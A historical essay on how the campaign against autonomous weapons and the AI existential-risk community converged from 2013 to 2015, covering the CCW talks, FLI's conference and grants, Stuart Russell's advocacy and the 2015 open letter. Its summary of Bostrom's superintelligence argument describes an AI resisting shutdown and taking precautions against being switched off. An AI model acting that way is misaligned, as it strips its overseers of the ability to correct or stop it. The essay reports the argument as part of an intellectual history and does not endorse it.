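# Killer robots and existential risk: how two debates about AI met, 2015–2017

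## What were the two debates, and who was in them, before 2015?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups, has sought a treaty to ban such weapons. When the Campaign began, a few philosophers, mathematicians and physicists were working on a separate subject, existential risk from AI. This is the danger that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

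The people in the two debates had little to do with each other until the debates met between 2015 and 2017. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young organisation that aims to reduce extreme risks from powerful technology, hosted an open letter against autonomous weapons, which thousands of AI researchers signed. In 2017 it paid for *Slaughterbots*, a short film on the same theme.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

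The US Department of Defense adopted much the same definition in 2012 and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, kept it almost unchanged when it rewrote its policy in 2023. Most of the argument is about the word "select". A person always decides to send a weapon out, so the question is whether a person has also chosen the particular thing it hits.

A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon. British crews flew armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan from the ground, and the government told parliament in 2012 that every shot depended on the crew's commands. A homing missile is usually not autonomous either. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator has picked the target, or a specific group of targets such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" does not count as a specific group, so a missile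 sent to find one would be autonomous.

The Phalanx, a gun that ships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, counts as autonomous because its automatic mode fires without waiting for an order. Hardly anyone wants it banned. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, the British defence ministry stressed that a human operator watches over the whole engagement, according to the group's *Campaign launch in London*. The Pentagon waives its top-level review for guns of this kind when they defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attack, target only objects and allow an operator to intervene. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, excludes them in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) as autonomous but not lethal, because their targets are missiles.

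None of these excuses applies to an armed quadcopter that searches for people. Someone launches it towards a neighbourhood with a description of whom to attack, and its camera and software pick out a person who fits. It then strikes with nobody watching, and whoever launched it cannot say beforehand who will die. Russell compares this kind of autonomy, which requires no consciousness or malice, to that of a chess program, whose author writes the code but does not choose the moves.

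Armies in 2013 already owned a weapon that falls between these cases. A sensor-fused shell flies to an area that a commander has chosen, scans it, and strikes the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats from a British group that works on weapons law, pointed out that a tractor or a school bus has a warm engine too. On Article 36's account, such a shell is tolerable because it searches a small area for a short time, so the commander can know what else is likely to be there. The commander knows less as the area grows or the time lengthens. On this view, the boundary depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how engineers build it.

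### Meaningful human control

Article 36 also supplied the phrase that later dominated the diplomacy. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Richard Moyes (2016) recalled that his organisation coined "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to describe what is at stake as weapons become more autonomous.

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this settled very little, since a human sets some of the parameters of any mission, however autonomous the weapon. It also quoted the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine, which held that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided someone could show that the system applied the laws of war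 properly.

Article 36 went further, asking that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, why a given object was suggested as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who judge the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each attack separately. One attack may include several objects, but a machine that moves on to new attacks, each needing a fresh assessment of the surroundings, is no longer under human control. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough, because a soldier who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, has no meaningful control over the attack.

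Pentagon policy uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the military to decide what is appropriate. People in the debate also distinguish a human "in the loop", who must choose or approve the target, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Just Security, a law and policy forum, roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

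### The Campaign and its first arguments

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. By then nine organisations sat on its steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the work, and Article 36. The launch announcement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), includes biographies of the spokespeople, several of whom came from earlier disarmament campaigns. Jody Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the cluster-munition campaign. Technical knowledge came mainly from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of roboticists, philosophers,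 physicists and lawyers led by Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield.

Campaigners wanted to ban the development, production and use of autonomous weapons before armies had them. They had a precedent in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch had also worked for.

Their first argument was that machines lack the judgement to protect civilians as the laws of war require. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell in February 2013 to ask for his support, it raised the possibility of robots shooting children who were playing with toy guns. If the argument is only about error rates, it weakens as recognition software improves, and American and British diplomats have since contended that automated targeting could spare civilians.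 Article 36 made a more durable argument that no formula gives the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, that the law relies on people to make that moral judgement, and that handing it to software would change the law itself. Whether one accepts this depends on whether one thinks the law exists only to secure good outcomes or also to ensure that a person decides.

The campaigners also warned of an "accountability gap". If a robot kills the wrong people, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or one of the manufacturers should be held responsible, and if none of them is, none has much reason to be careful. Russell reports that defenders of the weapons see no new gap, because the law already deals with people who launch an attack with criminal intent or criminal negligence. That law covers a reckless commander well enough, but it works less well when a commander took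 every reasonable precaution and the weapon then did something nobody foresaw.

The moral objection differs in that it would apply even to an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Williams said at the launch that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines crosses "a fundamental moral line". In a memo that November, Article 36 asked whether it is consistent with human dignity to base a decision to kill on broad parameters, applied mechanically.

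The launch announcement also listed the dangers of an arms race in robotic weapons and of governments going to war more readily once their own soldiers were safe, but it gave these less space than the legal argument.

### The CCW and how it decides

In May 2013 the campaigners gained an official ally in Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, whose report to the Human Rights Council called on governments to adopt national moratoria. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts.

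The CCW is a UN treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in protocols, each covering a type of weapon, and members can add new ones. There are five, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be a natural sixth.

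The first meeting took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014, and its mandate was only to discuss questions about the emerging technology. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* named meaningful human control as the main point of common ground. Reaching Critical Will had reason to be pleased, since it belongs to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, one of the Campaign's steering members. Governments could welcome the phrase without committing to much while its meaning was still undecided. Moyes himself observed two years later that different actors used it in different ways.

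Agreement on a phrase is some way from a treaty, because the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how a clear majority at the November 2026 meeting backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and after a night of concessions the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status. Veterans of the Campaign already knew the weakness of the consensus rule from experience. Governments had concluded the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW, after talks inside it had failed to produce a ban.

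### Superintelligence and alignment

The other debate had its best-known statement in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. No one had built one, and Bostrom was concerned about what would follow if someone did.

Bostrom summarises the argument in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press. He imagines a very capable system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. The system doesn't hate people, but it would harm them by competently pursuing the wrong goal. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and the atoms in their bodies could be made into more. Bostrom holds that most final goals would have similar implications, because almost any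 goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence is skill at reaching goals and does not by itself determine which goals a system has. He uses it to answer the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are a silly thing to want. He also doubts that we could simply pull the plug, because a superintelligent system would foresee the attempt and take precautions. He asks how well the great apes would fare against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck. Both replies assume a system that pursues a fixed goal over long stretches and plans far better than we do, and in 2014 a sceptic could fairly doubt that AI research would produce one.

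This leads to the practical problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Bostrom splits it into finding a goal that would really be good for humanity and working out how to build a system that has it. By his account, nobody knew how to do this, though researchers had ruled out several plausible approaches.

### Who worked on existential risk, and what AI researchers thought

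Around 2014 the field was tiny. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where philosophers and a few scientists studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, had helped to start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under another name in 2000. Its staff, based in Berkeley, worked on mathematical questions such as how to design an agent that would let its makers switch it off. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark were among the five founders of FLI in 2014. These institutes, their funders and their supporters are often called the existential-risk community. Many of the supporters came from effective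 altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

Few of these people built AI systems, and most people who did thought the subject remote or faintly embarrassing. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members reported that they were generally sceptical about runaway machine intelligence and large-scale loss of human control over AI, though they favoured more research on making complex systems behave predictably. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

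Bostrom could point to evidence on the other side, a survey of experts he had conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The median estimate gave even odds that machines would reach human level by the middle of the century. Only about a third of those invited replied, and one of the groups polled was the audience of a conference on human-level AI, so the result deserves some caution. A researcher could also expect such machines within decades and still think there was nothing useful to do about them yet.

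### Two circles that barely touched

The Campaign's leaders were lawyers, aid workers and professional campaigners. Foundations, private donors and, in some cases, governments funded its member organisations. The existential-risk institutes employed philosophers and mathematicians, and relied on universities and a few wealthy people from the technology industry. One of them, Tallinn, gave money to the Berkeley institute, CSER and FLI.

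The two groups also worked differently. The campaigners collected examples, applied the laws of war to them and lobbied governments for a prohibition, as they had done with landmines. Bostrom thought the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because too many people in too many fields had reasons to continue. He hoped instead that the technical problem would be solved in time. Both sides objected to the *Terminator* films, for different reasons. Sharkey told reporters that killer robots were computer-directed weapons with no will of their own. Bostrom complained that the danger lay in the mind a machine might one day have, not in robots in particular.

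The two debates overlapped in a few places. Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works to eliminate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, sat on the Campaign's steering committee, and the existential-risk institutes were also concerned about nuclear war. Russell had answered the email from Human Rights Watch by proposing that computer scientists adopt a rule against writing algorithms that can decide to kill people. By 2014 he was also warning in public about superintelligence.

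## How did people worried about superintelligence come to work on killer robots?

At first, Stuart Russell was the only link between the two debates. He had been asking since the 1990s what would happen if AI research succeeded. Human Rights Watch raised the question of autonomous weapons with him in February 2013, and by early 2014 he was advising one of the institutes that studied existential risk. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) covered both subjects in a conference, a research agenda and a round of grants.

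### Russell's older worry

Human Rights Watch had some reason to think Russell would listen, since he belonged to its Northern California committee and had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. Its email still puzzled him, because the group had spent four decades investigating atrocities committed by people. In reply he proposed a rule for his own profession, which needed no treaty and which he thought any normal person would accept. He has since written, a little ruefully, that people don't associate the words "sensible" and "normal" with arms control diplomacy.

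Russell's worry about the success of his own field was much older. The last chapter of the textbook he published with Peter Norvig in the 1990s was titled "What if we succeed?", as Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*. Late in that decade Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most people in AI did not care to discuss the long-term effects of major advances. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was then investigating the social implications of AI research, mentions the workshop in its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

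So Russell's concern about superintelligence did not come from the weapons campaign. The campaign may have made him more willing to voice that concern in public, since his best-known early warnings date from the year after the email, but the dates alone are not enough to show this.

The GiveWell notes record Russell discussing both subjects in one sitting and treating them quite differently. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of an ethical problem that people were already debating. US policy required a human operator to authorise drone strikes, but he thought engineers could easily modify the drones so that an operator could send one out to find and kill people who met programmed criteria. A fully autonomous weapon needed only a combination of a few existing technologies, whereas a rescue drone or a flying ambulance would be harder to develop. He also thought a treaty was still possible,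 because military thinkers disagreed about whether the weapons were worth having.

Nobody had a rigorous way to study very capable AI. Russell gave several reasons why his colleagues avoided the subject. It had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some experts took any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their work, and most had projects that would produce results sooner. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to work out a technical framework. He expected them to need a few years to publish it and get some results, after which government science agencies might pay for a full programme. The notes end with four people to consult: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Bart Selman of Cornell, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Nick Bostrom.

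That spring Russell discussed both subjects in an article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking and Tegmark sat with him on the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge centre (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014). The Independent published the British version, *Stephen Hawking*. The four used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine, to argue that people should not dismiss such machines as fiction. They listed the dangers of AI in the order they might arise, starting with autonomous weapons, then economic upheaval, then machines that could outwit financial markets and political leaders. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

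That article gave the weapons one sentence, as an existing case that made the distant one, superintelligence, harder to dismiss. The sentence was imprecise in describing the UN as advocating a treaty to ban the weapons. The UN's independent expert had asked only for national moratoria, and the CCW had agreed only to talk. The campaigners had no reason to object. The Campaign's website lists the American version among its resources, as Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and quotes the passage on weapons.

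### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Ten months after the GiveWell conversation, FLI held something like the retreat Russell had described, though with far more people and over a long weekend. The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and names nearly eighty people in the group photograph. Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support. Horvitz, Selman and Shanahan served with Russell on the scientific committee, and Bostrom gave a talk. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, which probably helped attract people who did not want to be quoted on the subject.

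Many mainstream AI researchers came, including Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, who headed the field's main international conference organisation. The three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, and Ilya Sutskever of Google also attended. The existential-risk side included Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from the institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. Economists, lawyers and investors came too, as did Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

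Hardly anyone came from the weapons debate. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Noel Sharkey, the best-known roboticist in the Campaign, did not attend. Heather Roff, a scholar of international ethics at the University of Denver, came closest to representing it. Her participant biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists lethal autonomous weapons among her research interests. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who had co-written a book on teaching robots right from wrong, worked on related questions.

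The timetable reflects the organisers' priorities fairly well. Russell spoke on the first morning about the long-term future of AI. His slides on that theme include a mock email in which an alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Sunday was about human-level AI. The first session covered whether and when it would come. In the second, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke about the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

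Military systems came up on the last morning, in a session on law and ethics whose main example was the self-driving car. If such cars halved road deaths in the United States, the organisers wrote, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The legal framework for "military systems & financial systems" was the last item in a list of questions. Roff was one of three speakers, along with a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement and a former American consumer-protection official.

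People in the existential-risk community saw the weekend mainly as a victory for their own cause. A post on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had founded, welcomed the list of famous guests as a sign of AI risk "going mainstream" (*Slides online from The Future of AI*). Little in the programme suggested that anyone at the event hoped to start a campaign on weapons.

### The open letter and the research agenda

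An open letter circulated at the conference, according to a researcher's diary of events at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and FLI then opened it to the public. Russell drafted it and signed first. The letter, quoted in World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), recommended more research to make capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Few engineers could disagree with that, and people who thought superintelligence was nonsense or who built weapons for a living could sign in good conscience. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, which shows wide agreement that AI should work as intended but doesn't show what the signers thought of killer robots.

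The document that accompanied the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), divided research into short-term and long-term priorities and put autonomous weapons among the short-term ones. They were the third of five topics in law and ethics, after liability for self-driving cars and the ethics of machine decisions and before privacy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the agenda with comments from the people at San Juan, including Roff, and it first appeared in the field's own magazine in 2015. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

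Their discussion there consists almost entirely of questions. Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war? Could anyone define autonomy precisely enough to ban them, and could anyone enforce the ban? If the weapons are lawful, how should armies fit them into the chain of command so that particular people remain responsible? How should "meaningful human control" be defined? Would the weapons make governments less reluctant to fight, or start battles by accident? Would they become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists"?

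Russell already favoured a rule against such weapons, but the agenda is neutral. Its references include *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban, and work by lawyers who oppose one. Neutrality suited a document meant to recruit scientists, and it left the question of a ban open, as the CCW had. Another of the five topics, professional ethics, concerned the role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI, the question Russell had raised with Human Rights Watch two years before.

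Weapons also appear in the technical part of the agenda, which divides the work of making AI robust into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, validity means making sure those were the right requirements, and security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system. Control concerns what people can do if a system turns out to be wrong once it is running. According to the agenda, it may be desirable to keep "some form of meaningful human control" over vehicles and weapons, whether the human must approve each action or only supervises.

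They then used Article 36's phrase again in the long-term half of the paper, for the different problem of controlling AI systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. A soldier loses control of a weapon when he knows too little about what it will hit, whereas a very capable general system might itself resist control, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

Russell and his co-authors opened the long-term half by defending it, but felt no need to defend the attention they gave to weapons, which governments were already discussing in Geneva. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and noted that people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. Any list of legal questions about AI in 2015 would have included weapons, as the CCW had just put the subject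 on its agenda. That is a simpler explanation for their inclusion than a wish to lend respectability to the rest.

### Musk's money and Roff's study

On 15 January 2015 FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial. He said the signatures of leading AI researchers had persuaded him. FLI planned to award about $6 million of this through a first open competition. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The funder described the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety.

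Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the results at the start of July, put the planned awards at about $7 million. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre under Bostrom to study strategy and policy. The rest averaged roughly $150,000 each. Many of the projects were technical, on topics such as how a system might learn what people want by watching them, how to prove that software is correct, and how a program can notice that it has met something outside its experience.

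One of the 37 was Roff's study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. That phrase still had no agreed meaning, and Roff proposed to start by working out which values it is meant to protect and what rules should follow for the design of hardware and software. She also planned a free public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, so that researchers could see which functions armies had already automated and how people still controlled them. She wrote in her summary that controlling such weapons was "not a problem for the distant future", a pointed remark in a competition that was also funding work on superintelligence.

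Roff's partnership with Article 36 was the first substantial link between FLI and an organisation in the Campaign. Article 36 said in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* that the work would bring together computer scientists, roboticists, lawyers and diplomats, and that the results would go into the CCW talks. It had been pressing governments to explain how they kept control of the weapons they already owned, and a public dataset would make it harder for them to answer vaguely. Some of the work reached diplomats as early as April 2016, when Roff and Moyes gave delegates in Geneva a briefing paper on meaningful human control and AI.

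Two other grants went to people connected to the weapons debate, but for work that went beyond weapons. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, received money for a book on who should pay when autonomous systems cause harm. Wallach got $180,000 for workshops where specialists from different fields could discuss how to control autonomous machines, including weapons. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in his proposal for supervising capable AI systems without having a person approve every decision.

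Open Philanthropy named the control of autonomous weapons as one of three examples of the range of work it was pleased to support, but left weapons out of its list of the most promising directions. Those were transparency, robustness when circumstances change, judging uncertainty correctly, forecasting and the learning of human values. It said it funded so widely because the field was too young for anyone to know which research would matter. On that reasoning, a weapons project was worth funding as one of many projects that might prove useful. FLI gave Roff's project more prominence, putting it in the short list at the top of its press release. This suggests the institute already saw some value in the subject, if only because the public could grasp it immediately.

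### Russell in Geneva

In April 2015, while the reviewers were still reading proposals, Russell went to Geneva to speak as an AI expert at the CCW's second meeting on autonomous weapons. The CCW had invited him to explain what autonomy meant, say whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them.

Russell disagreed with his allies about how soon fully autonomous weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners had said armies could develop them within 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops", and the British defence ministry thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in certain situations. Russell sided with the shorter estimates, arguing that small aircraft, software that recognises people and vehicles, and suitable explosives all existed and would not be difficult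 to combine. He also thought a weapon was in one way easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while an army can accept a weapon that works four times out of five and send three to make up for failures.

An observer from the robot-arms-control committee described Russell's talk in The New Atlantis (2015), an American magazine. Russell showed a film of small quadcopters building a structure together, controlled only by software. He also showed a picture of the Terminator and called it "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon make. He said a tiny drone can carry little firepower, so it would aim for weak points such as the eyes, though a gram of shaped explosive could pierce a skull.

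Russell had also decided to change the argument. He came to think the Campaign had made a strategic error by stressing accidental civilian deaths, because the American and British delegations could reply that the software would improve. He argued that this reply holds only if armies use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If more people use them, more often and against other kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. He also did not think appeals to morality and honour would move governments that distrusted one another's, so he appealed to their self-interest, warning that small, cheap killing machines would become weapons of mass destruction.

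Near the end of his speech, Russell brought the worry about superintelligence into the weapons talks as an argument for a ban. According to the New Atlantis account, he told the diplomats that they should look past the next few systems and ask where an arms race would end. He also asked whether it was wise, given "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", to begin by arming it. Russell's own recollection of the speech, published seven years later, does not mention this argument.

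This argument is weaker than the one about cheap weapons. Building a quadcopter with a face-recognition program does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would be dangerous whether or not armies had put weapons on earlier AI systems. The argument is stronger as a claim about habit, since governments that get used to letting machines decide whom to kill may find it harder to insist on control later, but nobody in 2015 had evidence on that.

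Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped shape the American policy, spoke in the same session. He accepted that the weapons carried risks, including that secret algorithms on opposing sides might interact in ways neither had planned. He said a person in the system could serve as a "human fuse" when things went wrong. He wanted governments to negotiate rules of conduct. The observer from the robot-arms-control committee suspected that such negotiations would end up legalizing the weapons.

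Russell says he became "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and the British. He attributed this to realpolitik, since countries with a military lead want to keep it. That is his guess, but it is consistent with the fact that none of the three countries that liked his position could expect to win a race in AI weapons.

According to the New Atlantis account, China's delegation called autonomous weapons a threat to humanity in its opening statement and cited Russell's and Hawking's warnings about AI escaping control. The source is an ally of the Campaign who was hoping for signs of Chinese support and who missed many of the opening statements, so the wording may have been milder than he suggests. Still, a major power was citing the warning about superintelligence in a debate about autonomous weapons, a year after the four scientists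 had given those weapons one sentence in their article about superintelligence.

Russell pursued both subjects that spring. A week after the Geneva session, he explained in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) why his field should aim for AI "provably aligned" with human values. On 15 May he lectured in Cambridge on the long-term question. The announcement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell public lecture at CSER May 15th*, introduced him as someone who had raised concerns about both autonomous weapons and strong AI.

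He came away from Geneva convinced that supporters of a treaty would need "more than PowerPoint presentations". At the end of May he took the case to other scientists in *Nature*, in one of four short commentaries on the ethics of AI. He wrote that researchers in AI and robotics had to decide whether to support or oppose lethal autonomous weapons, and that the technology was years away, not decades. He cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one on small aircraft that fly fast through buildings and the other on teams of drones that keep working when the enemy jams their communications. He wanted scientific societies to debate the issue and take positions, as physicists had done on nuclear weapons and biologists on germ warfare, and he warned that doing nothing was a vote for building the weapons. His appeal resembled the professional code of 2013 but was addressed to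 everyone in the field. On 6 June Tegmark (2015) recommended the commentary on FLI's website in *AI Ethics in Nature*, and before the end of July the institute was collecting signatures for a ban.

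## What did the July 2015 open letter argue, and does the argument hold?

On 28 July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter is 437 words long, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, whose writer thought it was more like a Facebook post than a rallying cry.

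The July 2015 open letter argued that armies would be able to build autonomous weapons within years. If one major power went ahead, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. Governments should therefore ban them before an arms race began. The drafters were broadly right about how soon engineers could build such weapons, and they had good reason to expect cheap copies. They gave much weaker reasons for thinking a ban would work, and they described it so loosely that Russell and Walsh have interpreted its scope differently.

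### Drafting and release

Russell was one of the letter's main authors, according to Communications of the ACM (2015). The letter's claim about timing repeats his commentary in *Nature* two months earlier, and its emphasis on cheap weapons matches what he had told diplomats in Geneva. Walsh told the journalist Michael Brooks that he was "an accidental activist", who began when some people asked him to collect signatures from colleagues. Tegmark answered administrative questions, and FLI hosted the text, checked the signatures and kept the list. Heather Roff, who had won her FLI grant at the start of the month, contributed to the letter and signed it, according to Business Insider's *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons*.

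The published letter does not distinguish its drafters from its signatories. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), two French scientists and an American philosopher, objected to this in their paragraph-by-paragraph critique, *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They suspected that some negotiation had taken place because of tensions in the letter's argument.

The organisers collected the first signatures privately and asked journalists to hold their stories until the evening before the release. They presented the letter in Buenos Aires at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international meeting. Walsh said he hoped it would help the UN talks, since the members of the CCW were due to decide in November whether to continue them. The letter does not mention the UN or the CCW. It refers to earlier treaties but does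 not say that the new ban should be one. On the day of the presentation, the Cambridge existential-risk centre (CSER) nevertheless announced it as a letter to the United Nations, in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

### The signatures

More than 1,000 researchers had signed the letter when Walsh wrote about it for The Conversation on the day of its release. A day later there were over 1,700, along with more than 11,000 people from outside the field, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Walsh put the number of researchers at over 2,700 on 14 August. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) later circulated a copy with 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. More than half of the researchers in Russell's count had therefore signed by mid-August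 2015.

In October 2013 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an ally of the Campaign, published a statement in which more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and other experts called for a ban, as Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled in Communications of the ACM. The 2015 letter drew more than ten times as many researchers, and much better-known ones.

The press focused on Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky, none of whom worked in AI research. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists all four as "other endorsers", along with Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Goose and an actress. The researchers who signed included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Eric Horvitz, who had helped lead the field's 2008–09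 panel on the long-term future of AI. Fourteen current or past presidents of AI and robotics societies and 21 of Hassabis's staff also signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

LeCun signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the machine-learning methods then transforming the field. Both had told Popular Science that talk of an AI apocalypse was largely irrelevant and bad for research. Tallinn and Huw Price, who had founded an institute partly because they took such talk seriously, also signed.

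Signing the letter committed people to rather little. Russell explained that someone could support a ban and still work on AI weapons without contradiction, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's unprovoked AI attack.

### Could armies build them within years?

The letter defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. According to the letter, it would be practically, if not legally, possible for armies to deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades".

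How plausible that is depends on the criteria. Ganascia and his co-authors pointed out that a weapon needs no AI to attack whatever is moving, but would need a great deal of it to recognise a man from a sketch while he tries to hide. They argued that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, a machine that learns from the same photographs will not do better. They also doubted that anyone could write the legal rules on sparing civilians in a form a computer can use. They expected these problems to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

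This is a good argument that nobody was about to build an autonomous weapon that reliably obeys the laws of war, but the drafters had not claimed otherwise. They were worried about warlords and dictators, who can use a weapon even if it makes terrible mistakes. Ganascia and his colleagues partly accept this when they remark that people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision. They also acknowledge that the difficulty of encoding the law would have strengthened the case for a ban.

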